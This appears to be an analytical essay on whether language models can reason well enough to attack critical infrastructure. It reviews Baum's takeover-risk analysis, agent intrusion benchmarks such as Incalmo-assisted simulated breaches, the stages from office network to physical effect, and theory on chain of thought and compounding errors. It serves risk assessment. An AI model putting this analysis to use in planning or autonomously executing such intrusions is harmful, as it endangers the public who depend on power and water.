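# Can language models reason well enough to attack critical infrastructure, and does their training data limit them?

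## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A large language model (from here on, a model) is a neural network that its developers train to predict text and then usually train further through feedback and trial and error. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure endangers a society, such as electricity, water, communications and satellites. These systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread to others. NIST, the US standards institute, gives an example in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook on protecting industrial computers. In the example, a power company loses the microwave network it uses to monitor its grid, a large generating unit goes offline, and the resulting imbalance causes cascading blackouts that affect water treatment, refineries and pipelines.

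Language models can write working software, including malware, and attackers already use them. Analysts disagree about whether a model could cause a major failure of critical infrastructure, or even a small one. Some argue that it could not, because of limits inherent to language models rather than shortcomings of the current ones.

### The sceptical argument

Set out as premises, the argument runs:

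1. Disrupting infrastructure takes open-ended reasoning about systems that the attacker has not met before.
2. Models only recombine material from their training data.
3. Recombining training data cannot do the work of such reasoning.
4. So models cannot disrupt infrastructure.

The third line does not follow from the second, but it seems to, which makes it easy to leave out. Much of the dispute depends on it.

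The premise about difficulty is at least a decade old. Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, wrote that an attacker who wants to do significant damage to a plant needs intimate knowledge of the automated process, the engineering decisions behind it and the design of its safety systems. Niskin (2025), in *Webs of Deception*, still listed deep technical knowledge of the target, along with access to its devices, as a requirement for any targeted attack. Recent cases mostly fit. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reviews about forty attacks on industrial organisations that the security company Kaspersky collected for the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary phishing, backdoors and ransomware. At an Israeli food producer, though, an intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors,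 and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, never affected the water because its developers had left the sabotage function unfinished and a mistake in its targeting check made it delete itself. Help Net Security attributes the whole difference between the two outcomes to knowledge of the machinery. This slightly overstates the role of that knowledge, since the mistake that triggered the deletion was a programming error that expertise in water engineering would not have prevented.

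The cases show that damaging a plant takes specialised knowledge, which is not quite the same as open-ended reasoning. Textbooks on refrigeration engineering explain how compressors fail, and an attacker who also knows which controls in a particular factory can make them fail has only a short inference left to make. Some disruption takes neither specialised knowledge nor open-ended reasoning, since ransomware can be used without understanding the plant. Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel carrier, shut down its supply lines and paid a $4.4 million ransom after a ransomware attack, according to BlueDot, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety.

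The premise about recombination comes from critics of deep learning, who hold that models perform statistical pattern recognition and form no general understanding of the world. Researchers at Bath and Darmstadt have defended a related view with experiments. The premise is hard to test as stated, because in a loose sense every proof recombines known rules and every program recombines known instructions. Three terms make it testable. Deductive capacity is the ability to derive correct conclusions and plans, over many steps, from the facts at hand. General deductive skill is deductive capacity that holds in any domain, including those where the system had little or no training data. Training-data dependence is how much a model's success at a task depends on having seen similar material in training. The sceptics' argument requires this dependence to be very high on the tasks that an attack involves.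 Hardly anyone would deny that some dependence exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote from evidence published before December 2025, lists unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems among the things that still gave leading systems trouble.

### Baum's analysis of 2024

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, gave the sceptical position a careful form. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, asked whether models could take control of the world and cause a catastrophe with it. Breaking into critical infrastructure appears in his paper as one means to that end. He drew up, mostly from earlier theoretical writing, seven characteristics that a takeover might require, and compared them with what researchers had observed in the models of the time:

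- intelligence amplification, or raising one's own cognitive capabilities
- strategizing, meaning plans for distant goals in the face of intelligent opposition
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity
- dangerous goals

Baum combined the seven characteristics in a deliberately simple formula, R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7). R is the risk of catastrophe. P_T is the probability that a system could take over, which depends on the first six characteristics. P_K is the probability that catastrophe would follow if it could take over, which depends on the seventh, its goals. Baum did not put numbers into the formula, and he warned that the characteristics might be neither necessary nor sufficient.

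Baum found traces of all six capabilities and large gaps in most. Planning was the weakest, and he thought it was arguably the most important. He cited an earlier test in which researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still makes sense with its word order reversed, such as "Alice likes Bob". GPT-4 failed even with a hint about the grammatical pattern. He listed a range of uses for models in hacking, including searching systems for weaknesses, writing components of malware and deceiving people into giving up access, but in each case a human attacker or tester used the model as a tool. He argued that to matter for takeover, a model would have to carry out operations autonomously and in pursuit of its own goals, and he saw a gap between that and the tools of 2024. He rated the chance that the models of the time could take over as low, perhaps very low. He was uncertain about future models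 but leaned towards low risk because deep learning seemed to him to have fundamental limits, though he noted that other experts disagreed about those limits.

This finding does not carry over to infrastructure, for two reasons. A takeover requires far more capability than a blackout, so a system can fall well short of a takeover and still be able to cause a blackout. A water company also has to worry about a human with a good tool, a case Baum could set aside because his subject was machines that act for themselves.

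His evidence is also old, since it comes from a July 2024 text and describes GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Half a year later, his description was still accurate for models working unaided. *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs* (2025) tested models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines each. The models managed reconnaissance reliably but could not complete a multistage attack on any network. Many of their commands were irrelevant, such as attempts to exploit vulnerabilities that did not exist, and many of the relevant ones contained errors.

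The same researchers then put software called Incalmo between the models and the networks, so that a model could choose high-level actions and leave the details to the software. With Incalmo, according to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, all six models tested at least partly reproduced a well-known data breach in simulation, without human direction during the attack. The simulated networks had no active defences, which made the job easier. Still, the gap Baum saw between a tool and an autonomous operator turned out to depend partly on the software around the model. Baum had allowed for this. He pointed to systems that pair a model with a separate planning algorithm, and suggested that models might contribute to risk mainly as components of larger systems. The software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions is called a scaffold. An agent is a model run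 in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the result and chooses the next action.

### How knowledge reaches a model

Whether a model "only recombines training data" depends on what counts as training data, and deciding that requires knowing how developers make a model. A language model is a neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. In the basic form of training, the network repeatedly receives a stretch of text from an enormous collection of books, web pages and program code, and predicts what comes next. The weights come to encode facts, grammar and habits of argument to the extent that these improve the predictions, without anyone writing them in.

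Two more kinds of training follow the prediction stage. In training by feedback, people or other models rate the network's answers, and the developers adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Training by trial and error uses tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and the developers adjust the weights to favour whatever led to success. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the prediction stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. "It just predicts text" therefore fairly describes a current model only at the start of its training.

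Knowledge can reach such a system by three routes.

The sceptical argument concerns what a model learns from its training text. That text plausibly includes textbook engineering, published standards, manuals and security research, but probably not the drawings and control programs of a particular power station. In *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, Fu and Gabriel (2026) describe their work at two gas-fired plants where site policy restricts engineering and operational data from leaving the premises. Data that never leaves the premises is unlikely to appear in training text. If training text were a model's only source of information, sceptics would have a strong case about any attack that depends on local detail.

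In-context information is what a model reads or observes while it works, as opposed to what it learned in training. An agent inside a network can open documents, list machines and watch how equipment responds. Assante and Lee point out that companies keep a significant amount of information about their industrial processes on ordinary office networks and that suppliers hold copies, so the documents may be easier to reach than the machinery. A model can use facts in these documents that it never saw in training, but it may still get them wrong. In the power-plant project, a model running on site could explain a plant's control logic to operators when other software gave it the right evidence. But when the engineers had a model reconstruct that logic from printed diagrams, they judged that it added avoidable uncertainty, and in the final design they gave the job to conventional software.

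Practice in simulated environments is trial-and-error training, or something close to it, in a setting built to resemble the task. The classic example is AlphaZero, which is not a language model. It reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Baum cites a similar example with language models, where researchers had models write a million new programming problems with solutions and then trained them on the results, which improved their coding. He thought such methods were too confined to single domains to matter for takeover. That objection is weaker for infrastructure, because an attacker may need only one domain. But practice requires a good simulator and a reliable way to score success, and both are easier to get for a computer network than for a chemical plant.

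An argument from missing training data has to rule out all three routes. Even if no document in a model's training text describes a given pumping station, we can't conclude that the model would be unable to attack it, because the model may be able to read the station's manuals on a stolen file server or may have spent thousands of simulated hours running pumps. Defining "training data" to include practice makes the premise easier to defend, but the premise then no longer identifies a limit, because developers can produce more practice whenever they can build the simulator.

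### From the office network to the machinery

Companies that run infrastructure use information technology (IT) to handle email, billing and documents. Their operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. NIST finds OT in all sixteen sectors that the US government classes as critical infrastructure.

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, adjusts the process. The controller is often an industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC). In a water tower, a PLC might read the water level many times a minute, start a pump when the level drops too low and stop it when the tank is full. Operators watch and adjust these loops from screens, and the more dangerous processes have separate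 safety systems that step in when conditions become unsafe.

NIST advises operators to keep the office and control networks apart, with firewalls or one-way links between them and separate passwords for each. An attacker who starts with a deceptive email to an office worker then has several barriers to cross. Not every operator follows the advice. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has been connecting to controllers exposed directly to the internet, according to Help Net Security.

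Assante and Lee divide an attack on industrial equipment into two stages. The attacker first breaks in and gathers information, then uses it to develop, test and deliver something that affects the industrial process. They developed this model for defenders and illustrated it with two campaigns, Havex, which collected information from thousands of industrial sites, and Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium enrichment. The table breaks the two stages into smaller steps and adds a last one, turning access to a controller into *sustained* physical impact, which is based on the question in the title of *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents.

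| Step | What the attacker achieves | Knowledge it mainly takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | A foothold in the office network or at a supplier | Common IT weaknesses, the organisation's staff and systems |
| Exploration | Lasting access, and documents about the plant | Network administration, and an eye for which documents matter |
| Crossing into OT | Contact with the systems that control equipment | How this site connects its networks |
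| Development and testing | A capability made for this plant and tried out on similar equipment | The physical process, its equipment and its safety design |
| Physical effect | A change in the process itself | The state of the plant at that moment |
| Sustained effect | A change that outlasts automatic protection and the operators' response | How the machinery and the people in charge of it react |

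Knowledge further down the table is more local and less likely to appear in any public text. The effects also differ in difficulty. Assante and Lee rate interrupting a control system as much easier than manipulating the process in a chosen way, and they rate the ability to strike again as among the hardest. Most of the attacks the public has seen lately have been interruptions. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) describes attacks that changed water pressure in some towns and led officials to advise boiling water as a precaution, but that appear to have caused only limited disruption.

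### Assisting, enabling and acting alone

"Can models attack infrastructure?" runs together three levels of threat. A model may assist a skilled attacker, who could have done the work anyway and now does it faster or against more targets. It may enable an unskilled attacker to complete something that was out of reach before. Or it may act alone, meaning that an agent carries out every step from entry to physical effect while a human supplies at most the goal. (Baum asked for more than this, since his autonomous system would also have goals of its own.)

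The sceptical argument applies much more strongly to some of these levels than to others. It does not apply to assistance, where an experienced engineer works out how to damage the plant and the model does routine work, such as writing code and translating manuals, that requires no reasoning about anything unfamiliar. An unskilled attacker needs the model to supply the process knowledge, so the argument's strength there depends on how well the three routes deliver that knowledge. The argument applies fully only to a model acting alone, because no human is there to notice when a plan has stopped making sense.

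Specialists disagree about the middle level. At S4x26, a conference on industrial security, Jimmy Wylie of the security firm Dragos tried to recreate FrostyGoop, a known piece of industrial malware, with AI coding tools. The tools sped up parts of the work but struggled with specialised industrial protocols, and the trade publication IIoT World concludes that AI makes such development faster without reducing the expertise it requires. BlueDot, by contrast, argues that AI reduces both the expertise and the time required. Neither case is conclusive. Wylie's trial is good evidence about assistance, but because he is an expert, it is only indirect evidence about what a novice could do. BlueDot's examples come mostly from office networks and ransomware, while its own account of infrastructure attacks stresses an understanding of physical processes. Help Net Security takes a position between the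 two. It argues that recognising which machine in an unfamiliar network matters, and why, is part of the scarce expertise, and that a model can now provide that part.

### How researchers measure hacking skill

Researchers may not attack a real power grid to test a model, so most evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The simplest kind is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained hacking puzzle solved by recovering a hidden string. A cyber range is a larger test that uses a simulated network, where an attack can run from start to finish and researchers can measure how far it gets. CTFs test single skills, but ranges also test whether a model can combine them and recover from its mistakes, which comes closer to testing deductive capacity.

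Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in the tested model's training data. It is a particular problem for CTFs because hackers often publish their solutions, so a model that seems to have solved a challenge may be reproducing a published solution. In that case, a high score supports the premise about recombination rather than refuting it. Zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, partly avoid this problem. A model that finds one cannot have copied the answer from a public report, although it may well have learned from reports of similar flaws.

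Scores also depend on the setting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which test results often seem to overstate practical usefulness, because tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. A range without defenders is a clear example. A poor scaffold can have the opposite effect and make scores understate what a model can do, sometimes by a lot. By BlueDot's account, the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku retrieved all 25 target files in one simulated network with Incalmo's help, while the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet retrieved only one without it.

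## Theory: what a language model can derive, and how errors add up

Only a theoretical argument could show that an attack is permanently beyond language models, because a better scaffold or a newer model may raise test scores. Sceptics can draw on two such arguments. The first is that the type of network behind language models can carry out only simple computations, and the second is that small errors add up until any long plan fails. Both concern chains of reasoning, so we first describe the kind of reasoning needed to deal with an unfamiliar system.

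### Deduction, induction and abduction

Deduction works out what follows from known facts. If the facts are true and the steps valid, the conclusion is certain. Induction generalises from cases. Abduction guesses a cause that would explain an observation and then tests the guess. Neither induction nor abduction gives certainty. (Usage varies. The philosopher Charles Peirce, whose scheme the survey *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025) adopts, kept "abduction" for forming the hypothesis and called the testing "induction".)

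Suppose one radiator in a house stays cold while the others are hot. A tenant who knows that a closed valve stops the water and sees that the valve is closed can deduce that the radiator will stay cold. A plumber who found trapped air in the last six cold radiators on the street may conclude by induction that cold radiators there usually have air in them. Most of the time, though, the tenant starts with a cold radiator and several possible causes, such as a closed valve, trapped air, sludge or a dead pump. The other radiators are hot, which makes the pump unlikely. If air is the cause, the top should be colder than the bottom, and letting the air out should help. The tenant checks both. If the radiator is still cold an hour later, sludge becomes more likely.

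The tenant needs deduction to work out what each guess predicts, but the rest is guessing and testing. Exploring an unfamiliar network or plant is mostly the same kind of work, because the explorer sees only that a machine responds or a reading changes, and has to infer why.

Deductive capacity is therefore only part of the bottleneck, because deduction works from known facts, and many facts about an unfamiliar system are missing. A tenant who has never heard of trapped air may not think of it, however good their logic, but even with mediocre logic they could spend an afternoon trying every valve in the house. Training data matters here mainly as a source of guesses, and quick, easy tests can make up for a shortage of them.

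There is little research on how well language models do abduction. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared abduction with deduction on short logic problems and found models less accurate at abduction. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) used fictional worlds, where remembered facts are little help, and found high accuracy as long as the world was simple and a single hypothesis was enough. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey with its own benchmark study, describes abductive reasoning in language models as being at an early stage. Written questions test only part of abduction, because the model has to name the best explanation without being able to check it, for example by opening a valve and seeing what happens.

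Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, deny that models perform abduction. They argue that the output looks like a search for causes because the models learned from text in which people recorded such searches, and that nothing in the process grounds an explanation in truth or verification. This objection is fair for a chatbot answering from memory, but much weaker for an agent that acts on its guess and reads the result, because the result tests the guess.

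### What a transformer can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on information from earlier positions. The model then outputs one new token, adds it to the text and runs again. It can answer a question at once, or it can first write intermediate tokens, known as a chain of thought, and use them as input for its answer.

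Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, information can go through only a limited number of operations in a row in a single pass, however long the question is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much intermediate tokens raise this limit. Earlier proofs had shown that a transformer that answers without intermediate tokens can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those that constant-depth circuits can solve with "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates. Such circuits can do many operations in parallel but few in sequence.

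Deciding whether one point in a directed graph can be reached from another is probably outside the class. An example is working out whether a message can get from one machine to another, given a list of which machines accept connections from which others. A model might answer correctly for a small network, perhaps from memory. But if the usual conjectures of complexity theory hold, no transformer that answers immediately can be right for networks of every size.

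With intermediate tokens the picture changes. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ T̃IME(t(n)² + n²)

Here n is the input length and t(n) is the number of intermediate tokens. CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many tokens. TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. The left half of the formula means that a transformer can reproduce t(n) steps of a Turing machine with t(n) tokens. The right half means that it cannot do much more, because a computer could simulate the transformer in roughly the square of the time.

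If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of n, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input. About n² tokens are enough for the graph problem. With a polynomial number of tokens (n², n³ or any other fixed power), the transformer can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, the class P.

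The proof constructs a transformer that simulates a Turing machine. Each token records one step of the machine: the state it entered, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved. To find what is currently written at a given place on the tape, the transformer uses attention to look up the latest token that records a write there, so the text it has generated serves as its memory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses a different method to reach a similar conclusion, that T intermediate steps allow T computations in a row.

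Merrill and Sabharwal study idealised transformers, which have simpler attention than real ones, numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text, and a modified form of an internal step called normalisation. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe a newer proof that covers the form of attention developers use, provided that the chain of thought can be as long as necessary. They also note that nobody has proved TC⁰ to be smaller than P, so the limit on immediate answers still rests on a widely believed conjecture.

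Given these results, the design of the transformer does not support the sceptical argument's unstated premise that recombining known material cannot do what reasoning does. A Turing machine only applies a short, fixed table of rules repeatedly, but with enough steps it can solve every problem in P, including problems nobody had thought of when the table was written. A polynomial number of steps can still be very large, and Merrill and Sabharwal think that so many passes through a large model would probably take too much computation to be practical.

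### Being able to represent a procedure, and learning it

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, as Merrill and Sabharwal say in their conclusion. A sceptic can therefore accept every theorem above and still believe that real models learn shortcuts.

Ordinary training can fail to teach a transformer a calculation that the network is able to represent. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers without showing its working. Trained only on questions and answers, it stayed below 1% accuracy, and a twelve-layer version did no better. The two-layer network quickly learned the first and last digits of the answer but never learned the middle ones, which depend on many pairs of digits at once. It reached 100% accuracy when the researchers instead started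 with examples that included the working, then removed a little more of the working at each stage until only the question and answer remained.

The gap also appears outside arithmetic. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested seven theories of what transformers can do in a single pass against trained networks on 19 tasks. Predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy. For instance, deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones is in TC⁰, but their small transformers could not fit even the training examples. They also tested five large pretrained models on 17 of the tasks with reasoning switched off. At the largest size, only two of those tasks were solved by even one model.

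*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) analyses chain of thought under an idealised account of learning, in which a network trains on short problems and must then handle much longer ones. With a fixed vocabulary, any step-by-step procedure guaranteed to carry over to the longer problems solves only problems in TC⁰, so chain of thought loses its extra power. It regains that power if the vocabulary can grow with the problem, so that each place in the working has its own label, and if the working records changes rather than copying everything out. In experiments, labels and recorded changes helped small transformers with longer problems, and similar formatting improved the answers of pretrained models.

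This is the sceptics' best theoretical support, because it implies that a skill learned on small cases may not carry over to large ones. But it applies only to what the network does by itself. An agent that writes and runs a dozen-line path-finding program solves the graph problem correctly at any practical size, even if its model never learned to trace long paths.

### The compounding-error argument

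Even a model with the right procedure may make mistakes while carrying it out. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this a general objection in 2023. As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) summarises it, if each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that a sequence of n tokens is entirely right falls as (1 − e)ⁿ.

The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a plan. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the plan, then a plan of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 95% reliability per step, a plan of 32 steps would succeed about 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19).

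*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that a plan can have ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of success drops to some level s. For an even chance, that gives about 14 steps at 95% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Pessimists usually use this argument, but it also implies that an improvement too small to notice on a single step can make a feasible plan ten times longer.

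Retries change the result even more. Suppose the agent notices every failed step and can retry it once. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which has probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. With a 99.75% success rate per step, the agent completes all 32 steps about 92% of the time.

The simple formula leaves out the agent's ability to recover from failures. Let q be the share of failures that the agent can notice and safely retry once, with the same chance of success as before. Each step then succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)qp, and the whole plan succeeds with that probability raised to the power of n. The table gives the results for 32 steps at p = 95%, which range from 19% when q = 0 to 92% when q = 1. These results are calculated, and measured success rates have to come from experiments on simulated networks.

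| Share of failures that a retry can repair | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
| --- | --- |
| None | 19% |
| Half | 43% |
| Four in five | 68% |
| All | 92% |

### *Faith and Fate*

The best-known study behind both theoretical objections is *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a problem of choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and accuracy on all three kinds of problem fell towards zero as the problems grew.

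They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed at larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. To see why, Dziri and colleagues drew each problem as a graph of elementary calculations and looked for pieces of that graph in the training data. The pieces appeared there much more often for problems that the model got right. When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from its training, 82.3% of its correct final answers had at least one mistake in the working. They concluded that the models were matching stored fragments of calculations rather than following the method. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) had found much the same in BERT, an older language model, which scored well on familiar logic problems by using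 statistical clues.

This is strong evidence for the recombination premise in the models of 2023, but later work has made it less convincing as a claim about transformers in general. Bai and colleagues got a far smaller network to multiply by changing how they trained it. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to how the problem is laid out, since each step of the long multiplication taught at school involves just two digits and a carry. Dziri and colleagues acknowledged at the time that they lacked the budget and access to test the largest models further.

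Their theory has lasted better than their scores, because it shows what the pessimism depends on. Let ε be the chance that a correct calculation goes wrong at the next step, and c the chance that an incorrect one comes right again. If sₙ is the probability of being on track after n steps, then

sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

and over a long chain sₙ settles at c/(c + ε). (In the original, c is an upper limit, so this value is a ceiling.) Dziri and colleagues took c to be tiny, because they were thinking of a wrong number turning into the right one by luck. With ε at 5% and c at 0.1%, a long chain ends up right about 2% of the time. But if an agent checks its work and puts 45% of its errors right at the next step, the figure is 90%, however long the chain. A steady rate of error does not doom long plans unless recovery is rare.

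### Do the assumptions hold?

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors are independent. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the accuracy of the best model, answering without intermediate reasoning, fell below 50% within 15 turns. This was partly because earlier errors made later ones more likely, which makes accuracy fall faster than the formula predicts. When the experimenters planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own, and larger models were just as prone to this.

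The effect disappeared in the models they tested that had learned through trial-and-error training to reason before answering. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, could do only a handful. GPT-5, which reasoned first, could do 2,176. If the formula held, that would require about 99.99% reliability per step. However, adding numbers from a list is far simpler than running an attack, and the experimenters had supplied the plan.

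Errors can also be linked because they have a common cause. *Beyond Exponential Decay* distinguishes idiosyncratic errors, which vary from one attempt to the next, from systematic ones, which come from gaps in knowledge and recur. Trying again can fix a slip in arithmetic but not a misunderstanding of what a machine is for. The distinction matters for attackers because they can repeat the entire attempt. If a plan has a 19% chance of success and fails only because of idiosyncratic errors, ten attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. If it fails because the agent lacks a fact, repeating it doesn't help. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on agents that work for a long time, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption that the data do not confirm. Long runs tend either to go well or to fail completely, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

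Failures are easiest to notice when a task is split into small steps with clear answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that solved a 20-disk puzzle in over a million steps without an error. For each step, the system collected several answers from language models and continued only when one answer led the vote by a large enough margin. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model calculate a checksum in 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones, and also used repeated answers to make the arithmetic reliable. *LEAD* (2026) argues that models stay stable over long chains only if the task is broken up like this, and that larger models alone do not solve the problem. These tasks all have exact rules and a known state at every moment, which an unfamiliar network lacks. An agent attacking such a network can see at once that a password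 was rejected, but a wrong guess about which machine matters may produce no error message, and the agent can build on it for hours.

Voting also has the advantage of taking place before the agent acts. A wrong answer that loses the vote wastes some computing time, but a wrong action on a live system can lock an account, alert a defender or change the system so that the rest of the plan no longer works. In a plant, a failed action can do even more harm. If one failure in five ends the attempt, the chance of success falls back to 68%, even for an agent that notices every mistake and retries wherever it can.

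## Experiments on reasoning away from the training data

Theory does not settle whether a trained network has learned a general procedure or only fragments of worked examples. Researchers test this by changing a task so that it differs from anything the model is likely to have seen, then measuring how far its accuracy falls. A large fall suggests that the model depends heavily on its training data. Developers of the leading models rarely publish that data, so unless researchers train their own model, they usually have to guess how much the changed task differs from it.

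### Familiar tasks with altered rules

The simplest way to move a task away from the training data is to change one of its rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* with eleven tasks, including arithmetic, programming, logic, chess and music, and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. In one task, the models added two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and 5 + 5 is written 11. The method is the same as in ordinary addition, except that the carry comes at nine instead of ten. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right 100% of the time in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9.

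A model might fail such a test because it misread the instructions. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which number follows a given one in base 9. It answered correctly 90% of the time, so it had mostly grasped the rule but often failed to apply it in the test.

GPT-4 also did worse on other altered tasks, even when told to think step by step. It correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when list positions were counted from one instead of zero. Its accuracy at judging whether the opening moves of a chess game were legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6% when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, where guessing would have scored 50%. Its accuracy on logic problems fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when the premises contradicted common sense.

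Accuracy also depended on how common the altered rule was. GPT-4 added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarely appear in text. The table shows its accuracy at two-digit addition with step-by-step reasoning, by the number of solved examples in the prompt.

| Number base | No examples | 4 examples | 16 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
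| 8 | 60.2% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 79.7% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 68.4% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 70.6% | 88.7% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the gap did not close. But accuracy in base 9 more than doubled without any change to the model's weights, which matters for an agent that reads about its target as it works. The comparison somewhat overstates how much such an agent would gain, since solved examples of exactly the right task help more than a manual does.

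Memory may not explain the whole gap. Wu and colleagues point out that addition in base 11 may be harder because it involves an extra digit, and that people with little time might also do worse under unfamiliar rules. They also found that models that did well on the ordinary version of a task tended to do well on the altered one, and concluded that models both reason and recite. The newest model they tested was GPT-4, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the eleven tasks on models from 2026. Researchers have since moved on to other unfamiliar material, such as altered hacking puzzles and the games of ARC-AGI-3, whose rules the player has to discover.

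### School mathematics with changed details

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) made a smaller change, keeping the rules and replacing only the details. It turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular test of primary-school mathematics, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Other versions added conditions, or a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question with such a remark, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

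They tested 25 models. The table gives results for four of them.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant remark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as support for their view that models match patterns from training data and do not reason logically. The three effects differ in how well they support this view. New names and numbers lowered most models' scores by only a few points, and the researchers concede that the difference would not be statistically significant under a test that their critics prefer. Longer questions sharply lowered small models' scores but hardly affected those of o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained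 to reason before answering.

The results with irrelevant remarks are more convincing, because the remarks lowered every model's accuracy. Some models did no better even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the remark. However, a few remarks read like instructions. One question asks how much more the bread costs than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful person might wonder whether to leave out the donated items.

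By late 2024, the effect of length had disappeared in the best model and the effect of distraction had shrunk but was still large. We can't know from the study whether models from 2026 are still distracted this way. Such a weakness would matter in an attack, because an office network contains thousands of documents unrelated to the plant.

### In-context learning and the claim of no existential threat

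The Bath and Darmstadt researchers asked more broadly whether models acquire new abilities at all as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If reasoning or planning emerged in this way, a developer might produce a dangerous model without expecting to.

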